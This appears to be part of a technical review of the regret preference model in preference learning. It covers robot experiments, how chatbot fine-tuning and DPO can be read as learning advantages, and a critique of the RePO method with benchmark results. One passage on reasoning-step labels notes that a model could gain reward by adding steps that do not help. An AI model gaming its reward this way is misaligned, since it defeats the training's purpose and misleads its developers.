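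Another experiment in the paper shows how poorly segment labels determine the advantages of single steps. When the researchers used the same kind of learned advantage to weight each action separately, the average success rate with 500 labels dropped from 78% to 67% with a simple network, and from 78% to 63% with a transformer. The single-step version did worse as segments got longer, and most of the decline occurred by about 16 steps. Each label constrains only a sum over 64 steps, which makes it harder in practice to act greedily on a learned advantage, although that approach worked well in grid worlds with three-step segments.

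### Rewards, longer tasks and physical robots

None of these experiments measured whether a learner had recovered the reward. CPL and PPL don't estimate a reward, and P-IQL learned an advantage instead. One could test this directly by learning a reward on one robot, changing the robot's body or surroundings, training again on the learned reward, and comparing the result with training on the true one. Zeng and colleagues did this with a reward learned from demonstrations, which they transferred to a simulated ant with two disabled legs.

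Recovering a reward from the learned policy would be difficult in these tasks, because CPL's fixed-variation policies give only crude log-probabilities for single actions. In *PAWS*, the trained policies' action probabilities also correlated only weakly with the expert's on recorded behaviour. The rank correlation was 0.22 for policies trained with whole-segment weights and 0.05 with single-step weights.

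The tasks were also short. Each MetaWorld episode involves one manipulation, such as opening a drawer, and a 64-step segment covers much of it. A test of longer tasks would keep the segment length fixed and add stages, such as putting an object in the drawer and closing it. This would show whether labels on early segments still help when most of their consequences come much later.

All the results in this section come from simulators. No published work appears to have tested the regret preference model on a physical robot, in driving, or with a vision-language-action model (a network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements). Such a test would be easy to miss, because many robotics papers use "regret" in its older, online-learning sense. A physical robot has no oracle, so people would have to supply the labels. The simulated results suggest collecting at least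 several hundred comparisons, and training a behaviour cloning policy on the same recordings to check that the labels help.

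## Applying the regret model to language models

Companies that fine-tune chatbots already collect many human comparisons, so data are less of an obstacle here than in robotics. An annotator typically reads a conversation and picks the better of two possible next replies. The regret model's contribution depends on how one turns the conversation into an MDP.

### Turns and tokens

In a turn-level MDP, the state is the conversation up to the user's latest message, an action is a complete reply, and the transition is whatever the user writes next. In a token-level MDP, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the transition just adds that token to the text.

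In text generation, token-level transitions are deterministic and known in advance. A program can also go back to any point in a text and try another continuation, which is hard to do with a robot. If two complete replies answer the same prompt and nothing follows them, the learner can compare their regrets without planning, but only because the regret and partial return models are then equivalent.

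The planning problem returns if annotators compare unfinished texts, because regret depends on the best way to continue them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token continuations. Sampling a few continuations from the current model takes little compute, but this only estimates how well that model would finish the text, and its endings may be much worse than the best one.

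At the turn level, transitions depend on the user. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Iterative Policy Optimization* that real users are generally unavailable during training and that faithful simulated users are hard to build. Regret and partial return differ again, because a reply affects the rest of the conversation.

Suppose a user asks for "the football results" and is equally likely to mean either of two sports. A correct final answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Asking which sport the user means lowers the score by 0.1, because it uses up some of the user's patience, but the chatbot can then answer correctly.

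| Reply | Expected immediate reward | $Q^*$ | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses the sport and answers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Asks which sport | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

An annotator who follows partial return picks the guess 65% of the time. One who follows regret picks the question 60% of the time.

### What chatbot fine-tuning learns

Knox and colleagues (2023) apply this distinction to the methods behind ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Llama 2. The developers of these systems fitted a function $g$ to comparisons of single replies and called it a reward. They then trained the chatbot to give replies with a high $g$, ignoring the rewards of later replies. This amounts to setting the discount factor to 0 and treating each reply as a separate task.

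If $g$ really is a reward, that choice is strange for a conversation. The chatbot in the example would always guess instead of asking its question, because the benefit of asking comes one turn later. The comparisons can't support the choice either, since partial return labels on single replies contain no information about $\gamma$.

If annotators follow the regret model, the same procedure makes sense. The function $g$ is then the optimal advantage, which takes the rest of the conversation into account. The reply with the highest $g$ is the best one whatever the discount factor, so the chatbot asks its question. This changes the interpretation of $g$ but not the training code. Developers often generate the reply with token-level reinforcement learning, giving $g$ as the reward at the last token and zero before it. Knox and colleagues regard this as one way of searching for a high-scoring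 reply, and it works under either interpretation.

Jiang and colleagues prove a related result for training on single replies. If the new policy's replies have an expected $Q^\pi$ at least as high as that of the old policy's replies in every state, the new policy does at least as well over whole conversations. Training on one reply at a time is therefore sound, provided the score accounts for the rest of the conversation.

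Their experiments measure how much ignoring future rewards lowers returns. Two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, negotiated in six games, with a reward only at the end of each negotiation. In each of four rounds, the researchers collected 400 conversations and retrained one of the negotiators on either an estimate of $Q^\pi$ or the immediate reward. The table gives average returns on new negotiations, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

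| Game | Before training | Immediate reward only | Score includes the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist sale | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Ultimatum game | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| CaSiNo (camping supplies) | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job interview | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Alliance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Including the future helped most in games with several issues to trade off. It made almost no difference in the Craigslist sale and none in CaSiNo. The scores came from the outcomes of the deals, so the experiment doesn't show whether human labels reflect the same foresight.

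### Do annotators look ahead?

Knox and colleagues show that if annotators' preferences follow the regret model, fine-tuning learns an optimal advantage and uses it correctly. It is a conjecture that annotators' preferences do follow this model. In the conference talk *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, Knox (2023) calls it "our hypothesis" and uses it to explain why fine-tuning works so well. The success of chatbots is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because many replies that are good immediately are also good for the rest of the conversation. The delivery game provides better evidence, but its players knew the rewards and could see the whole map.

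There is also a reason to doubt the hypothesis. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that annotators undervalue clarifying questions because they see only the conversation so far. These annotators may prefer a complete answer that assumes too much. Partial return predicts this choice in the football example, but an annotator who follows regret could also make it if they underestimated how well the chatbot would use the user's answer. Knox is an author of both the hypothesis and the suspicion, and I would not expect both to hold for the same annotators unless they made such a mistake.

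To test the value of looking ahead, Zhang and colleagues simulated the two turns after each clarifying question, in which a user answered and the model gave its final answer. They ranked the questions by how often that final answer was the one the user wanted, then trained three models on these rankings with DPO. For comparison, they trained the same models on rankings from a reward model fitted to single-turn preferences. The scores below measure how well the final answers matched those the users expected, out of 100.

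| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Plus single-turn rankings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Plus rankings by the later answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Rankings that used the later answer were clearly better. However, every model in this table always asked a question, and no annotator chose between a question and a direct answer. The results show that the single-turn reward model lacked useful foresight, but the cause could be its training data, its limited accuracy or the annotators' judgement.

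Ordinary chat data can't show whether people's preferences follow regret or partial return, however many labels there are. Any preferences that follow regret also fit the partial return model perfectly if the learner can treat the optimal advantage as a reward. A decisive test needs a conversation in which the rewards are known, as they were in the delivery game, and a negotiation would work well. Researchers could teach people the value of each item, stop a negotiation halfway, and ask them to compare accepting a deal worth 3 points with making a counter-offer likely to bring 6. People should prefer accepting if they judge by partial return and the counter-offer if they judge by regret. Researchers could then change what people believe about the other negotiator to see whether mistaken beliefs explain any short-sighted choices.

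Such a study also has to calculate regret. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) introduces a benchmark that could help. It includes a planner that finds a good strategy for asking and answering, and it scores chatbots by regret, the value a whole dialogue loses compared with that strategy. The benchmark doesn't test how people form preferences, but a similar planner could supply the regrets for a study that does. The benchmark's planner works with a fixed set of meanings and actions, so its regrets are relative to that set.

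Comparing segments of several replies would further separate the regret and partial return models. If $\gamma = 0$, as in standard fine-tuning, the partial return of a segment counts only the first reply. Two conversations with equally good first replies would then tie, even if one later went badly wrong. *InterMT* (2025) has suitable human data, with judgements of both single turns and whole conversations that mix text and images. It found that training on more turns improved predictions of later preferences, and that predictions got worse further ahead. It didn't compare regret with partial return, and no study up to late 2026 appears to have done so with human preferences over conversations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that training pipelines don't yet widely use multi-turn preferences.

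### Reading DPO token by token

DPO, which is the one-step case of CPL, treats a whole reply as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in _From $r$ to $Q^*$_, show that the same loss also has a token-level reading. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for leaving the reference model, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s).$$

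Because each token fully determines the next state, the right-hand side is the token's optimal advantage. Over a complete reply, these advantages add up to the summed reward minus the prompt's value, which is the same for both replies. DPO therefore fits token advantages even though annotators judge only whole replies.

This is consistent with the regret view but can't be used to test it. The derivation requires two complete replies to the same prompt, and regret and partial return predict the same choices under those conditions. Suppose one of two solutions to a maths problem has a wrong digit halfway through, and a correct answer is worth 2. Partial return subtracts the 2 at the final answer, where the reward is missing, while regret subtracts it at the wrong digit, where the mistake occurred. Both models give the correct solution a 0.88 probability of being preferred. If both solutions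 stop before the answer and the mistake can't be corrected later, partial return predicts a tie, while regret still predicts 0.88.

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether DPO can locate mistakes by inserting a wrong salary and a wrong job level into a correct summary of a post about a job interview. Both errors stood out in the trained model's token scores. This example is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how accurately DPO locates mistakes in general. As with the 64-step robot segments, each label constrains only a sum, so the model has to learn from patterns across many replies how to divide that sum among the tokens.

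The researchers also used beam search, which keeps several promising partial texts during generation, to find replies with high probability under the trained model. Using five beams raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%, as judged by GPT-4. More beams produced much longer and worse summaries, as expected when a search optimizes an imperfect reward too strongly. The partial return model explains this result equally well.

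### Regret with a reference model

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, published in June 2026, adapts PPL's behaviour regret to text in a method called Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO). RePO is based on the idea that people who read an unfinished argument imagine how it will continue and compare it with what the writer could have done instead, so their judgements depend on more than the steps they have seen.

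The paper makes a related criticism of automatic labels for reasoning steps. A common method scores a step by how often sampled continuations from it reach the right answer. That score estimates a value, but training often treats it as a reward. If three steps have success rates of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, the last step didn't improve the success rate, yet adding up the scores gives it a reward of 0.8. A model could then gain reward by adding steps that don't help.

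RePO defines the regret of a step as

$$V^*(s) - Q^{\mu}(s,a) = -\alpha \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \alpha \bar D(\mu \,\|\, \pi^*; s,a),$$

where $\mu$ is the model that wrote the text and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model. The last term is the cost of that model's expected future departures from the optimal policy, as in PPL. The first term differs from PPL's because it measures each probability relative to the reference model. As a result, regret can be negative. With $\alpha = 1$ and no future departures, a token has a regret of −0.59 if the optimal policy gives it a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.5.

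The two methods also have different justifications. Cho and colleagues worried about confusing poor policies with bad luck. The RePO paper accepts that this confusion doesn't arise in text, and relies on the psychological argument instead.

RePO estimates the future cost from the recorded text, as PPL does, but over the rest of the reply instead of a fixed number of steps. A variant, RePO_det, is for data without the writer's probabilities. In both versions, later tokens count more, as later actions do in PPL. By the published formula, the last token of a 200-token reply has about 6.9 times the weight of the first, and a token in the middle has about 1.7 times. In a maths solution, the final answer therefore gets the extra weight.

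### Unfinished solutions

According to the paper, RePO naturally ranks a finished correct solution above an unfinished one. The paper's lemma states that the final step of a correct solution has no more regret than the average step at an earlier point, if the policy that generated the solution is closer to the optimal policy than to the reference model. The printed proof reverses a sign, and the lemma fails in simple cases. For example, if the optimal policy generated the solution, and both it and the reference model assign the last token probability 1, that token has zero regret. At an earlier choice between two tokens, the optimal policy might assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the reference model assigns 0.5 to each. With $\alpha = 1$, the average regret at that earlier choice is −0.37, which is lower than the last token's regret.

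The researchers also tested the claim by removing the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions and training on up to about 30,000 extra comparisons that favoured the complete version. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the extra data raised DPO's accuracy from 72.6% to 77.7% with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 85.2% to 88.6% with a 4-billion-parameter one. RePO's accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. The researchers conclude that RePO already had the preference for complete solutions that DPO needed to learn.

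The weighting is a simpler explanation, since the added comparisons train DPO on the ends of solutions, which RePO already emphasises. The baseline is also uncertain. In the paper's main results, DPO reaches 77.3% with the smaller model and no extra data, and most of its apparent gain from the added comparisons disappears when measured against that figure.

### How RePO performed

For general chat, the researchers took 16,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and had four Qwen models answer each one. GPT-5-mini scored the answers, and each comparison paired the best answer with another chosen at random. For maths, a Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each training problem, and a program paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, giving about 63,000 comparisons. No human annotators took part, so the experiments can't test the psychological argument.

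The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on these comparisons. They compared the results with DPO, three variants of it (IPO, RPO and TDPO), and KTO, which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. The table shows the percentage win rate on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, and the percentage accuracy on GSM8K and the harder MATH problems.

| Method | Arena-Hard, 1.7B | Arena-Hard, 4B | GSM8K, 1.7B | GSM8K, 4B | MATH, 1.7B | MATH, 4B |
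|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.4 | 44.5 | 77.3 | 87.9 | 53.4 | 56.7 |
| IPO | 21.9 | 47.8 | 79.5 | 88.9 | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| RPO | 17.7 | 41.9 | 69.1 | 90.3 | 50.3 | 63.4 |
| TDPO | 14.5 | 30.9 | 64.1 | 90.7 | 48.8 | 62.8 |
| KTO | 30.4 | 63.9 | 79.7 | 90.8 | 54.4 | 67.4 |
| RePO | 27.1 | 60.1 | 80.5 | 90.6 | 54.5 | 65.5 |
| RePO_det | 26.6 | 59.9 | 80.7 | 91.1 | 54.8 | 65.7 |

RePO beat DPO in every column, but KTO did better than RePO in four of the six. On AlpacaEval 2, another chat benchmark, RePO had the highest raw win rates, 43.7% and 60.1%. When the researchers sampled maths answers with five random seeds, KTO averaged higher than RePO on GSM8K and MATH at both model sizes, although the smaller model's gap on GSM8K was negligible. KTO doesn't use regret, so a method evidently doesn't need it to do well on these tests.

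Results on other problems and models were mixed too. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions unlike the training problems, RePO scored 20.6% to DPO's 16.9% with the smaller model, but 22.4% to DPO's 27.2% with the larger one. RePO_det raised the MATH accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 42.2% to 46.5%, more than any baseline, but lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 82.0% to 80.4%.

The maths comparison also favoured RePO, because the researchers tuned settings only for RePO and RePO_det, which ended up with a learning rate ten times that of the baselines. The chat comparison was fairer, since they tuned settings for every method and all of them ended up with the same learning rate.

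Knowing which model wrote each reply made little difference, as RePO and RePO_det scored within a point of each other throughout the table. RePO's lead over DPO probably comes mostly from the weighting of later tokens and, in maths, from the tuning. Giving DPO the same token weights and tuning it equally would show how much of the lead could be due to regret.
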